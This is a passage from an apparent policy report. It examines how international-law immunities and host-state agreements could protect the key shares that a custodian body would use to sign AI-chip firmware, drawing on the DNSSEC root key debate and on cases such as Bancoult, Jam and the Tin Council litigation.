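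Michaelson's other, more immediate argument was that a ceremony would fall short of its quorum if visa or immigration problems kept five of a facility's seven officers out of the United States. PTI could probably still sign, because IANA requires emergency procedures in case too few volunteers are available, and PTI had already managed with reduced attendance during the Covid pandemic. Since April 2020, PTI's policy has also allowed it, in an emergency, to make extra signatures further ahead and store them until they are due. Michaelson accepted that the fallback worked, but he worried that people would lose trust in the process if it became routine, since the outsiders who are supposed to watch the staff would no longer be in the room.

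He suggested Geneva or Singapore, where ICANN already has offices, and described both as legally and technologically stable. He left open whether the new site should replace an American one or be a third. Replacing a site would keep the existing ceremony schedule, while adding a third would require a new schedule and raise running costs.

Christopher Hawker made a similar appeal on the mailing list of RIPE, a forum for European network operators. His message, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (Hawker, 2025), urged readers to ask for one of the modules to be moved to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, to protect it from political instability and bias. Hawker also wrote that section 4.2(b) of the contract between ICANN and PTI prohibits PTI from performing its functions outside the United States, an obstacle Michaelson had not mentioned.

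If Hawker read the clause correctly, the root key's location depends on a contract between two closely linked California nonprofits, which they could amend without an act of Congress. The process would not be quick, though. When a review team recommends an amendment, two of ICANN's councils must approve the recommendation by a supermajority (Heineman and Koch, 2025, *IANA Naming Function Review 2*). The US government might also object, whatever its formal powers.

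The review team told Michaelson that the matter was "out of scope" and that it would pass his comment to the ICANN Board, which could determine who in ICANN should deal with it, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025). This is a narrow reading of the team's job. ICANN's web page about the review, *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, describes the scope as including whether the contract's requirements still meet customers' needs and whether to consider amendments. A clause that keeps all the modules in one country would seem to fall within that scope.

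On 14 September 2025, the Board approved the team's four recommendations, none of which concerned location. ICANN has since reported that work has started on the recommendations and on "two comments" from the final report. One of the two is probably Michaelson's, but ICANN does not appear to have announced any decision on where the modules should be.

The next regular review may also come later. The old rule required it by September 2028, five years after the Board convened the last one. The team recommended counting the five years from the delivery of its final report instead, which would move the date to about 2030. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* reports that the Board approved longer review cycles in 2026.

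Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports Internet infrastructure, long ago planned sites in the same two countries for a service that signs records for national domains, so practical difficulty doesn't explain the lack of progress. It opened a facility in Singapore in June 2011 and planned others in Zurich and in San Jose, California, according to CircleID's *Internet Groups Inaugurate 1st of Three Cyber Security Facilities* (2011). An ICANN vice president took part in the news conference. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Press Conference Transcript*, a speaker for the group says the only significant difference from the root's arrangements is that two of its three sites are outside the United States, "in very neutral countries". A Singapore government agency was the local host, so the state knew about the facility and had agreed to it from the start.

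Moving one of the root key's modules to Geneva would prevent the US government from blocking signatures on its own, because the Swiss site could keep signing. But the US government could still forge signatures with the complete key at the remaining US site, and the Swiss government would gain the same ability. Each additional site with a complete copy makes blocking harder and forging easier. To protect against both, ICANN would have to divide the key into shares, which neither Michaelson nor Hawker asked for.

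### Keys held by treaty-based organizations

Some bodies within or linked to the United Nations hold keys with the legal protection that ICANN lacks, but they publish much less about their arrangements. Their keys are also less powerful than the root key, so host states have had less reason to interfere with them.

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization collects data from several hundred monitoring stations that can detect nuclear explosions. The stations sign their data so that the Commission can tell whether it was altered in transit. The private keys are therefore at the stations, in dozens of countries, often in the care of a national institution of the country that the station helps to monitor. Agreements between the Commission and the host states cover the stations. The Commission vouches for the stations' public keys from Vienna, where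 a headquarters agreement with Austria protects its premises.

This is the closest of these examples to a network of key shares on foreign soil, and it would still work fairly well if a host state turned against it. A state that captured a station's key could sign false readings from that station but not from any other, and stations in other countries would usually record the same explosion. Governance key shares would have the same advantage only while the number of captured shares stayed below the threshold.

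The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves most of the sensitive keys in its Global Digital Health Certification Network with the participating countries. The network, launched in 2023 with technology from the European Union's Covid certificates, lets one country check health documents that another has issued. Each country signs its own documents with private keys that it keeps at home under its own law. WHO distributes the corresponding public keys and vouches for which authority each one belongs to. Someone who took over that function could add a false authority to the list or remove a real one, but could not sign documents with any country's existing key. An agreement with Switzerland protects WHO's headquarters in Geneva, but WHO does not appear to say publicly which building or country it keeps the key for its own part of the system in.

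The UN itself issues a signed travel document for officials, the *laissez-passer*. Since 2012 it has contained a chip like those in ordinary passports, and border officers can check the signature on the chip against the UN's public key. The UN issues the documents from New York and Geneva, and treaties protect its property in the United States, Switzerland and many other states. It does not appear to publish where the signing key is, which might be a sensible precaution. A custodian body could hardly keep the locations of governance key shares secret, because the states relying on them would want to know which governments could reach each one.

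## Do the immunities of an international organization cover a cryptographic key?

An international organization's immunities probably cover a cryptographic key if a treaty or statute grants those immunities and the organization keeps the key under its own control. No court appears to have decided the question for a cryptographic key, but the usual clauses are broadly worded, and judges have applied them to computer files. The answer is less certain when a contractor runs the equipment, or when the host state's law gives less protection than the usual treaties do.

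*Immunity from legal process* prevents national courts from hearing claims against an organization, giving it orders or enforcing judgments against it. *Inviolability* prevents the host state's agents from entering, searching or seizing something without the organization's consent. A site that stores keys would need both, because a government could try to obtain the keys through a court order or by sending the police.

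### The 1946 Convention

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) is the natural model for a custodian body's protections. Section 2 gives the UN and its property immunity from every form of legal process, so a judge in a member state could not order the UN to sign a file, as an American judge ordered Apple to do in 2016. The UN can waive this immunity, but only expressly and in a particular case, and no waiver extends to enforcement. If the UN let a supplier sue it and lost, the supplier still could not send bailiffs to take the UN's equipment.

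Section 3 makes the UN's premises inviolable. It also protects the UN's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it, from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". This protection applies against legislation as well as acts of the police and courts. Section 4 makes the UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, inviolable wherever they are.

Under section 9, member states may not censor the UN's official communications and must treat them at least as well as those of foreign governments in matters such as priority and rates. Section 10 lets the UN use codes and send its correspondence by courier or in sealed bags, which have the same immunities as diplomatic couriers and bags.

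Other sections protect people, and the power to waive varies:

| Protection | What it might cover at a key site | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from legal process (section 2) | Lawsuits, and court orders to sign or not to sign | The UN, expressly and case by case, but never for enforcement |
| Inviolable premises (section 3) | The vault and the offices around it | No waiver clause, but the UN can let the police in |
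| Property immune from search and seizure (section 3) | Modules, smart cards and servers | No waiver clause, but the UN can consent |
| Inviolable archives (section 4) | Key shares, backups and logs | No waiver clause, but the UN can release documents |
| Uncensored communications, codes and bags (sections 9 and 10) | Partial signatures and replacement parts | No waiver clause, but the UN can consent to inspection |
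| Officials' immunity for official acts (sections 18 and 20) | Operators on the staff | The Secretary-General, or the Security Council in the Secretary-General's own case |
| Experts' immunity, including from arrest (sections 22 and 23) | Outside inspectors on a mission | The Secretary-General |
| Immunity of member states' representatives (sections 11 and 14) | Delegates attending a meeting about the key | The government they represent |

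The Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Convention creates no similar duty to waive the organization's own immunity or open its archives.

A custodian body would have to decide who could waive its immunities. If a director could waive them alone, a host state would only need to persuade or frighten one person. The founding treaty could instead require as much agreement for a waiver as for signing with the key.

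If the custodian body were part of the UN itself, the Convention would cover it. A separate organization would have none of these protections until its founding treaty, an agreement with each host state, or national legislation granted them. A second convention, from 1947, covers the UN's specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. *IGO Immunity* (Swaine, 2016), a law professor's memorandum for ICANN, notes that the United States has not joined this second convention.

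Copying the 1946 text would also fail to reproduce some of its strengths. A state that has joined the Convention cannot drop the immunities without leaving the UN. If the UN and a member disagree about what the Convention means, the UN can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which both sides must accept as decisive. An organization outside the UN system could not request one, so its founding treaty would need another way to settle disputes quickly enough to matter before an update expired.

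### The module as property

An HSM that the organization owns is clearly property, and so are its smart cards and the servers around it. A state that had accepted terms like section 3 could not lawfully unplug the module, open it or pass a law nationalizing it. Section 7 exempts goods for the UN's official use from import and export restrictions. A custodian body would want the same exemption, because some countries restrict trade in cryptographic equipment.

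Deliberately cutting power to one building to stop a module working is probably a "form of interference", but the Convention doesn't require anyone to supply electricity. The supply would have to be covered by a more specific promise, of the kind host states make in headquarters agreements.

The property clause also gives limited protection against copying. If a host state's technicians copied a key share and left the module working, they would have illegally searched the organization's property. But if someone else made the copy and sold it to the host state, the state could argue that it had not interfered with the organization's property, because the organization would still have its module. In that case, the organization would need the protection of archives, which covers information.

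### The share as an archive

Whether a key share counts as part of an organization's archives is debatable. Archives normally contain records of what an organization has said, done or received. A share records none of these things and is more like an official seal. But it is also stored information that is valuable only while secret, and English judges have treated secrecy as the main reason for protecting archives. The logs of each signing are easier to classify because they are records in the ordinary sense.

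Much of the English case law comes from the collapse of the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985. The British order that granted the Council's immunities gave its official archives the same inviolability as those of an embassy. In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, the Council tried to stop private companies from using its documents in a lawsuit. Some of these had allegedly been stolen from its premises, copied there illicitly or obtained by bribing or deceiving its staff.

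The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the questions of law on assumed facts. The barrister Sydney Kentridge argued that inviolability protects documents only against action by the host state, so even a thief could use a stolen document as evidence. Lord Bridge rejected this, reasoning that the purpose of inviolability was to keep the communications private and that a court that let the thief use the document would be condoning the violation. However, a document lost its protection if an officer of the Council had handed it over with authority, or if the recipient could reasonably assume the officer had authority.

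A custodian body could reduce this second risk by announcing that nobody, including its director, has authority to release a share. It should also be careful about sending logs to member governments. The litigation raised the question of whether a document still belonged to the Council after the Council had sent it to a member, and a custodian body should plan as if any log it sends will no longer belong to it.

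In *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the UK Supreme Court applied similar rules to a leaked diplomatic cable. In 2010 Britain declared a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, whose inhabitants it had removed in the early 1970s. Bancoult, who chaired a group representing the islanders, argued that the real aim was to stop them from returning. His main evidence was a 2009 cable in which the US embassy in London described a meeting with British officials. Newspapers published it after WikiLeaks obtained it. The British government replied that the cable was part of the embassy's inviolable archive, so an English court could not use it.

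The judges accepted much of the government's view of the law, including that an archive can contain any physical item that stores information and that copies have the same protection as originals. Lord Sumption added that electronic files qualify if the embassy's staff control access to them. Under his test, a document's origin and content are irrelevant, so nobody claiming protection for a key share would need to show that it resembled an ordinary record. He also thought that a host state must take reasonable steps to stop other people from violating the archive.

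Bancoult could use the cable all the same. Nobody had shown that it came from the embassy's archive, and WikiLeaks might well have got it from the State Department or another recipient, where it was no longer under the embassy's control. The cable had also become so widely available that it had no confidentiality left to protect. (Bancoult still lost the case, because most of the judges thought that the cable could not have changed the outcome.)

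If a key share counts as an archive, it should remain protected after a theft. The host state would have to return a stolen copy and could not lawfully use it to sign anything. However, the chips would still accept a signature made with enough stolen shares. If someone published the share online, the legal protection would probably end too. The custodian body would have to redivide the key into new shares before anyone collected enough of the old ones.

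Host states might also claim an exception for national security. In 1946 a Canadian court convicted a man named Rose of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy, partly on the basis of documents that a defector had taken from the embassy. The court reasoned that a state's right of self-preservation overrode immunity. The UK Supreme Court called the decision controversial but did not have to decide whether it was right. A government that wanted to seize part of a key to the world's AI chips would almost certainly cite national security, so a custodian body's treaty should explicitly rule out such an exception.

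### Signing as official communication

The partial signatures that the sites send to be combined are official communications between parts of one organization. A rule like section 9 would forbid the host state from censoring them, and the right to use codes would let the organization encrypt them. A state that blocked only the custodian body's traffic would clearly be in breach.

The 1946 protection for "codes" fits less well when the organization sends the finished signature to chip owners. The word then meant ways of hiding a message, while a digital signature hides nothing and changes what machines do in other countries. A government might forbid local data centres to install the signed firmware and argue that the organization was still free to communicate. The ban would apply to the data centres, which have no immunity. The parties would therefore need to promise separately, in the main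 AI agreement, to let their companies load properly signed firmware.

Sealed bags could help protect modules from tampering during delivery. The UN's bags have the immunities of diplomatic bags, which the host state may not open or detain. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, diplomatic bags may carry articles for official use as well as documents. A server card seems to qualify, although section 10 of the UN Convention mentions only "correspondence". A new treaty could easily clarify this.

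### How American law differs

The UN has broad immunity in the United States because the country has joined the 1946 Convention. For most other organizations, the starting point is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which covers only organizations in which the United States participates and which the president has designated by executive order. A custodian body without American participation could not get immunity under the Act, even if its vault were in the United States.

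The president can also withhold, withdraw or limit the Act's benefits in light of an organization's functions, or revoke its designation. President Reagan used this power in 1983, when he designated Interpol, the international police organization, but withheld the provision that protects property and archives from search. President Obama extended that protection to Interpol in 2009. It would be dangerous to rely on these immunities to protect a governance key, because one government could remove them overnight by executive order.

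*Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains how the Supreme Court later narrowed the immunity from suit. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a development bank in Washington, had lent $450 million to an Indian company for a power plant. The IFC's ombudsman found that the company had not met its environmental and social obligations and that the IFC had not supervised it adequately. Local farmers and fishermen, who said pollution had ruined much of the surrounding land, air and water, sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. They could not sue it in India because it had immunity there.

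The Act gives organizations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. The IFC argued that the phrase meant the almost absolute immunity governments had when Congress passed the Act. In February 2019 the Supreme Court held that it meant the immunity governments have when the plaintiff files the suit. Since then, people have been able to sue many organizations in American courts over commercial activities sufficiently connected with the United States. Justice Breyer dissented, partly because the core work of some organizations, including the IFC, is arguably commercial.

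American courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Deciding which rules apply to chips looks like regulation, so a lawsuit over a refused signature would probably fail. Buying modules or renting a building looks commercial, so a supplier could probably sue over an unpaid bill. The custodian body might weaken its position by selling operating licences for a profit, because a court could then compare it to a software company.

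However, *Jam* left the protection of property and archives unchanged. A separate provision of the Act makes an organization's property immune from search and confiscation and its archives inviolable, with no exception for commercial activities. Even a supplier that could sue the custodian body would therefore have no right to look inside the vault. But the provision is narrower than section 3 of the UN Convention, because it does not mention requisition or "any other form of interference". An American official might argue that closing a site or keeping its staff out was neither a search nor a confiscation.

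An organization's founding treaty can grant more immunity than the Act does, if Congress implements the treaty. The International Monetary Fund has absolute immunity from suit on this basis. A custodian body with an American site should insist on the same arrangement and on full protection for its property. A president might still withdraw from the treaty, but that would usually take longer than an executive order and attract more attention.

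### A European test based on functions

Some courts decide what to protect by asking what an organization needs to do its job. *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) is a useful example because the disputed documents were in another institution's building.

In July 2016 Slovenian investigators searched the country's central bank because they suspected its governor and other staff of abusing their powers in the restructuring of a commercial bank. They took all the governor's emails, along with everything on his computers from 2012 to 2014. The governor also sat on the council that governs the European Central Bank (ECB). The Slovenian bank objected that some of the material belonged to the ECB's archives, but the investigators carried on. The ECB challenged the seizure in the Slovenian courts and lost.

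The European Commission then took Slovenia to the EU's highest court and won. The judges held that the EU's immunities exist to prevent interference with its functioning and independence. Its archives therefore include documents in any medium that relate to its tasks, even if a national central bank holds them. The Court rejected Slovenia's arguments that the ECB should have to show that the seizure had disrupted its work, and that the ECB had failed to label its archives properly. National authorities could ask the ECB for access, or ask the EU courts if the ECB refused.

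A key share would likely pass this test, because it exists only so that the custodian body can perform its main task, and a government that took it would threaten the body's independence. In American courts, an organization's immunity from lawsuits depends on whether the activity at issue is commercial. That test suits governments better than organizations, because organizations have no sovereign acts to contrast with commercial ones. *A Functional Framework To Balance Accountability With The Needs of International Organizations* (Chang, 2021) proposes that American judges look instead at whether the core of a lawsuit overlaps with the organization's function and purpose. Under that approach, a challenge to a signature would fail, but a dispute unrelated to the organization's function might go ahead.

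A functional test can be risky if judges apply it case by case, since a host state could argue that the organization could manage without a particular key share. The Slovenian judgment avoids this problem by protecting all documents that relate to the organization's tasks. The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result on different grounds in *World Bank Group v. Kevin Wallace, et al* (April 2016), in which men accused of bribery wanted internal World Bank documents for their defence. The Court held that the immunity covered the Bank's entire collection of documents, according to Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada*. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Bank did not have to show that immunity was necessary in the particular case, because its founding articles contained no such condition.

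The Slovenian case is less encouraging about speed, because the judgment came more than four years after the raid and the Slovenian authorities still had the documents when the Court held its hearing in June 2020. If the investigators had taken a key share, they would have had four years to try to extract it. The judgment interprets EU law, which the Court treats as separate from the law of other international organizations, so a custodian body in Ljubljana or Vienna could cite it only as an analogy.

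### Rented rooms and contractors

A custodian body might save money by renting a locked cage in a commercial data centre and paying the owner's staff to look after the equipment. Its legal position would then depend on details that customers renting ordinary server space don't usually consider.

The first question is whether the cage counts as "premises", a word the UN Convention does not define. A room that the organization leases and controls probably qualifies, but a shelf in a hall full of other customers' servers probably does not. If the cage doesn't qualify, the police may be able to enter the building lawfully, and the custodian body would have to rely on the legal protection of the cage's contents.

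Section 3 protects the UN's property "by whomsoever held". If the custodian body's treaty used the same words, a module that the body owned would remain immune in a contractor's hands. But many cloud companies rent out the use of their own modules, in which case the company would own the device and the custodian body could own only the share. Copying diplomatic law would be a mistake here because, as Lord Sumption noted in *Bancoult*, it generally protects an embassy's movable property only inside the embassy, although the archives are inviolable everywhere.

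The share's status as an archive would then depend largely on who controlled it. If the custodian body's officials held all the smart cards and the contractor supplied only space and electricity, the share would arguably still be under the organization's control. If the contractor's employees could activate the module, a court might decide that the organization had handed the share to an outsider. The Slovenian judgment might not help the organization, because the EU judges refused to treat the national central bank as a third party on the ground that it was closely integrated with the ECB, and a commercial landlord has no such relationship with its tenant.

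The contractor has no immunity, even if the module and the share do. A court could order the contractor to switch off the power or hand over its visitor records, and might forbid it to tell the customer. An order to open the cage might well violate the custodian body's immunity, but the technician on duty is unlikely to refuse police officers on that ground.

The rental contract can also create a problem, because commercial contracts often say that local courts will settle disputes. Swaine thinks that agreeing to a court's jurisdiction would probably waive an organization's immunity from suit, though judges would read the waiver narrowly. A custodian body should replace that clause with an arbitration clause and state that nothing in the contract waives its immunities. It should also own the module and employ everyone who can activate it. These precautions would remove much of the convenience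 of renting, which is a good reason not to keep a key share in a rented cage.

### People who cannot sue

The main objection to strong immunity is that it leaves injured people without a court. The Indian farmers in *Jam* could sue only in the United States. They won in the Supreme Court, but the lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at its core had taken place in India. In Haiti, a cholera epidemic linked to poor sanitation at a UN peacekeepers' camp killed thousands of people from 2010. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune.

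A custodian body could also do serious harm. Faulty firmware might damage a company's chips, or an official might wrongly refuse a licence for a hospital's computers. The owner would want quick compensation. If no court could hear the claim, the custodian body would have less reason to be careful, and governments would find it harder to defend the scheme at home.

The usual reply is that organizations can offer other remedies. Section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to provide ways to settle contract and other private-law disputes. In practice this often means arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges and agree to accept their decision. But an organization gives up little if it can choose which claims to hear, as the UN did when it decided for itself that the Haiti victims' claims did not fall within section 29.

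Another weakness, according to Swaine, is that someone registering a domain name has to accept whatever terms the system imposes, whereas a supplier who dislikes an arbitration clause can refuse the contract. Chip owners would be in the same position as the registrant, with more money at stake. Arbitration would be fair to them only if the founding treaty gave them a right to start it and the custodian body had no say over whether their claim qualified.

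This seems achievable without endangering the key. The treaty could let independent arbitrators award money to injured owners but not let them order or forbid a signature. The custodian body would need a fund or insurance to pay these awards, because its immunity from enforcement would prevent a winning claimant from seizing its assets. Owners who urgently needed a licence would still want a faster remedy than damages. An internal appeal panel could order officials to reconsider, as long as any new signature still went through the agreed procedure.

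### States outside the treaties

A state that has joined none of the relevant treaties owes a new custodian body very little. The 1946 Convention binds a UN member only once that member has joined it. By 2016, 162 of the 193 members had joined, some with reservations. The others are still bound by Article 105 of the UN Charter, which gives the UN whatever immunities it needs for its purposes in every member's territory. But Article 105 would not protect a custodian body independent of the UN.

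Some lawyers argue that customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, gives organizations at least the immunities they need to function. Others disagree, and states' practice varies too much for a custodian body to rely on customary law. According to Swaine, national courts generally decide whether an organization has immunity under their own law, informed by international law. A state could therefore grant immunity by statute without signing an agreement, but its parliament could later repeal it.

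A state outside the treaties could probably treat a module in transit through its airport as ordinary cargo, which customs officers could open, so the custodian body should route deliveries to avoid such airports. A non-member would still violate international law if it sent agents to raid a vault in another country, because the raid would breach the host state's sovereignty. The host state would have the clearest legal complaint, and the custodian body would depend on its willingness to make one.

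## What would an agreement with the host state have to say?

General immunities forbid a host state to search or seize an organization's property, but they leave many practical matters open, such as where the protected area ends, who must keep the electricity on and whether an engineer from a hostile country will get a visa. A headquarters agreement, a treaty between the organization and the host state, can settle these matters. A custodian body with key shares in five countries would have to negotiate one with each.

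Each agreement should be in force before the key share arrives. The World Health Organization opened a regional office in Alexandria on 1 July 1949, but its agreement with Egypt took effect more than two years later, according to the International Court of Justice (1980). When the office opened, Egypt had granted it only a temporary exemption from customs duties.

### What existing agreements contain

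The United Nations and the United States signed the agreement on the UN's New York headquarters on 26 June 1947 (United Nations, 1947). The Netherlands has signed two newer agreements that are closer to what a key site needs. One is with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that states have given up such weapons. The OPCW approved the text in May 1997 (OPCW, 1997). The other is with the International Criminal Court (ICC) and dates from 2007.

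The New York agreement protects a "headquarters district" defined in an annex, and the two sides can add buildings by further agreement. The OPCW agreement covers any building, or part of one, that the organization uses for its official functions, even occasionally and "irrespective of ownership". It expressly includes laboratories and equipment stores. Under that wording, a rented cage in somebody else's data centre would probably count as premises. But a host could still dispute whether the custodian body was using a particular room, so the safest text would include both a broad definition and a list of addresses.

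Dutch officials may not enter either organization's premises without consent. Both agreements presume consent in a fire if nobody authorized to give it can be reached in time. The International Criminal Court's version also covers other emergencies that need prompt action, including one that the authorities have reasonable cause to believe is about to happen. Presuming consent is sensible for an office building but dangerous for a vault, because a state that wanted to get in could cut the telephone lines and report smoke. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives embassies better protection. It has no fire exception, so firefighters need the head of mission's permission.

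Both Dutch agreements also let the organization make rules for its premises that override conflicting Dutch law there. If the government thinks a rule goes too far, it can take the dispute to arbitration, but the rule applies in the meantime. A custodian body could use this power to forbid anyone from activating a module outside the agreed procedure. A national law requiring otherwise would then have no effect inside the vault, at least until the arbitrators decided.

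The host would have to protect the site and keep its utilities running, as well as refrain from interfering. Under the OPCW agreement, Dutch police must take due care to prevent intrusions and disturbances, and must enter the premises if the Director-General asks. The authorities must use their powers to ensure that electricity, communications and other services are supplied. If a service fails, the OPCW gets the same priority as essential government agencies. This fills the gap that the 1946 Convention leaves on electricity. In return, the OPCW must let utility workers in to inspect and repair cables and pipes. Such visits would be good cover for tampering at a site that holds keys, so the custodian body should keep all cables and pipes that need outside maintenance well away from the vault.

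The OPCW agreement goes further than the 1946 Convention by making all outward official communications inviolable and listing software among them. Signed firmware is software, so similar wording would make it harder for a host state to stop the custodian body from sending firmware out.

Existing host-state agreements grant broad rights of entry. The OPCW agreement requires the Netherlands to admit staff, delegates and experts "whatever their nationality", whether or not it has diplomatic relations with their country. It must issue their visas free of charge and as promptly as possible. The International Criminal Court's officials have a right of "unimpeded entry" to the country and the court's premises, but to protect public order, the Netherlands may attach conditions to the visas of witnesses and outside experts.

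Host agreements vary more in their exceptions for security. The OPCW agreement has no general exception for national security, although visitors must comply with quarantine and health rules. The International Criminal Court must follow only the security directives it has agreed with the host. When Congress authorized the New York agreement, however, it reserved the right of the United States to safeguard its own security and to control foreigners' entry to anywhere except the headquarters, its immediate vicinity and the routes there. A custodian body should not accept a host that insists on such a reservation.

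All three agreements send disputes to three arbitrators, although in 1988 the United States and the UN disagreed about whether a particular dispute had to go to them. The Dutch agreements prevent a host from blocking arbitration by failing to appoint anyone. Under the OPCW agreement, if one side has not appointed its arbitrator after two months, the president of the International Court of Justice can do so. The president can also appoint the chair if the first two arbitrators have not agreed on one after another two months. The International Criminal Court's agreement has similar limits but requires three months of negotiation first. A host could therefore delay the tribunal for seven months under that agreement, while the firmware update in Aarne and Petrie's example lasts three months. A custodian body would need arbitrators appointed in advance, with the power to order the host to restore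 access within days.

### Similar status without a treaty

States created all three organizations by treaty. They might set up a custodian body more quickly without a treaty, for example as an association of their national standards agencies. Switzerland could still protect it under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), known as the Host State Act. The act lists 13 kinds of institution that may receive privileges, which can include inviolable premises, property and archives, and immunity from legal proceedings.

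Every institution must be nonprofit, useful internationally and active in international relations, and its presence must be of special interest to Switzerland. Two of the categories would suit a custodian body without a treaty:

- A *quasi-governmental international organization* needs a structure like that of an intergovernmental organization and must operate in at least two states. Most of its members must be states, public-law organizations or bodies with governmental functions.
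- An *international institution* needs a similar structure, governmental functions and international recognition. A policy document adopted by a group of states can provide the recognition, so a joint declaration by the states in a chip agreement might be enough.

International non-governmental organizations are not eligible. The act makes an exception for other international bodies that are widely recognized, play a key role in international relations, and work closely with states or intergovernmental organizations on their tasks. A private nonprofit like ICANN would probably have to rely on this exception.

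The disadvantage is that the host controls the terms. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, decides the scope of the privileges case by case, within limits that its *Host State Ordinance* (2007) sets for each type of body. The council can also limit how long the privileges last and revoke them if it finds abuse. The Swiss Federal Assembly's act also allows the council to grant privileges by international treaty, and a custodian body should insist on a treaty. Because the act allows the council to rescind agreements for abuse too, the treaty should have arbitrators decide whether abuse has occurred.

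### Clauses for a key site

The three New York and Dutch agreements were not written with cryptographic keys in mind. Some of their provisions would work well at a key site with small changes, but they contain no model for a few of the most important clauses.

| Clause | Nearest provision in the three agreements | What a key site would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, shares, credentials and logs are inviolable | OPCW: archives include computer data and anything else the two sides agree to add, and necessary equipment is inviolable | The names of all four items |
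| The protection covers equipment in transit | International Criminal Court: materials on their way to or from the court are inviolable, and sealed bags may carry them | The same promise from states on the route |
| The protection covers other people's buildings | OPCW: premises qualify "irrespective of ownership" | A ban on giving the landlord orders that affect the site |
| No compelled signing | International Criminal Court: a ban on measures that may affect the independence of certain staff | An explicit ban that covers everyone with credentials |
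| No compelled silence | None | A right to report any order to the custodian body |
| Entry for key officers of every nationality | OPCW: entry "whatever their nationality" | Visas issued in advance |
| Independent power | None, only priority in the public supply | A right to run generators and store fuel |
| Independent links | OPCW: a wireless transmitter, with the host's consent | Consent to a satellite link in the agreement itself |
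| Immediate removal of the share | OPCW: exemption from export restrictions, and inspectors may leave with their equipment | A right to leave without notice |
| Immediate erasure of the share | None | A statement that erasing a share is never an offence |

The OPCW agreement names chemical samples as inviolable alongside the archives. A sample is not a document and not quite equipment, so general wording would have left room for dispute over whether it was covered. A key share is similarly hard to classify, and the drafters could name it explicitly too. The host may also want the protected items described precisely, so that the custodian body cannot later claim protection for unrelated equipment.

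Compelled signing is harder to prevent. The Dutch agreements give staff immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. If an operator refuses to sign, a prosecutor might argue that the immunity doesn't apply because a refusal is not an act. The International Criminal Court's agreement comes closest to banning compulsion directly, because it forbids "any measure which may affect the free and independent performance of their functions". In the articles on judges and staff, however, this ban protects only Dutch nationals and permanent residents, whose other immunities are weaker than those of their foreign colleagues. A custodian body's agreement should extend it to every operator, including contractors and former staff who still know a PIN, and should explicitly cover refusals to sign.

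The OPCW agreement gives Dutch citizens and permanent residents on the staff immunity for their official acts but does not guarantee them immunity from arrest. Under similar terms, the custodian body should avoid employing the host's nationals as operators.

No provision in the three agreements prevents a court from ordering an employee to keep a demand secret. The closest is in the International Criminal Court's agreement, where the Netherlands promises to use its best efforts to tell the ICC about proposed or enacted laws that directly affect the ICC's immunities. That would give warning of a new surveillance law but not of a secret order. Host states would probably resist a complete ban on secrecy orders, since they often need secrecy when investigating spies or terrorists. They might accept a narrower clause that lets an investigation of an individual stay secret as long as it involves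 no credentials, modules or signing procedures. A determined intelligence service would ignore the clause, but an employee who disobeyed a secrecy order would at least have a legal defence.

Even the good rules on entry have gaps. A rule that says "as promptly as possible" sets no deadline, and a host could use quarantine rules to keep officers out during an epidemic. The custodian body could ask for visas lasting several years, issued when each officer is appointed, and for permission to bring in enough officers to sign under isolation. Because the host will worry that some officers are spies, the agreement could let it object to a named person, provided that the person keeps access until a replacement chosen by the custodian body arrives.

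An independent power supply seems easier to negotiate. The OPCW is exempt from restrictions on importing articles for official use. That exemption would presumably cover generators and fuel, though a large fuel tank would fall under local fire regulations.

### Leaving at short notice

A right to immediately remove or erase a share conflicts with the International Court of Justice's view of how an organization should leave a host. The case concerned the same WHO office in Alexandria. After Egypt signed the Camp David agreement with Israel in 1978, other states in the region wanted to move the office, and in May 1980 a regional sub-committee recommended Amman, Jordan. Before deciding, WHO's member states asked the court whether section 37 of the 1951 agreement with Egypt applied.

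The International Court of Justice's case summary, *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), quotes the section, which let either side ask to revise the agreement and, if a year of negotiations failed, end it with two years' notice. Some states argued that "revise" meant only changing particular terms, so the section did not apply to moving the office. Others argued that it could also mean ending the whole agreement, and that the drafters had wanted to prevent a sudden departure.

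The International Court of Justice left open which of these readings was correct and advised, by twelve votes to one, that WHO and Egypt had to cooperate in good faith in any case. They would have to consult each other about the conditions for a move. If WHO decided to move, they would have to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to WHO's work and Egypt's interests. The side that wanted the move would also have to give reasonable notice.

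The court did not set a fixed notice period. For guidance, it pointed to host agreements that require six months' or a year's notice, and to the general rule that a state must give at least twelve months' notice when a treaty only implies a right to leave. It also said drafters should pay closer attention to such clauses in future. The opinion was advisory, and the office stayed in Egypt.

A year's notice would be disastrous for a key share in danger, because a hostile host would have a year to try to extract it. The custodian body could find some support for shorter notice in the opinion. The International Court of Justice accepted that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and thought the most important consideration was the duty to cooperate in promoting the organization's purposes. If soldiers were at the gate, a few minutes' notice, or none, might be reasonable. But an operator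 deciding whether to erase a share should not have to rely on that argument.

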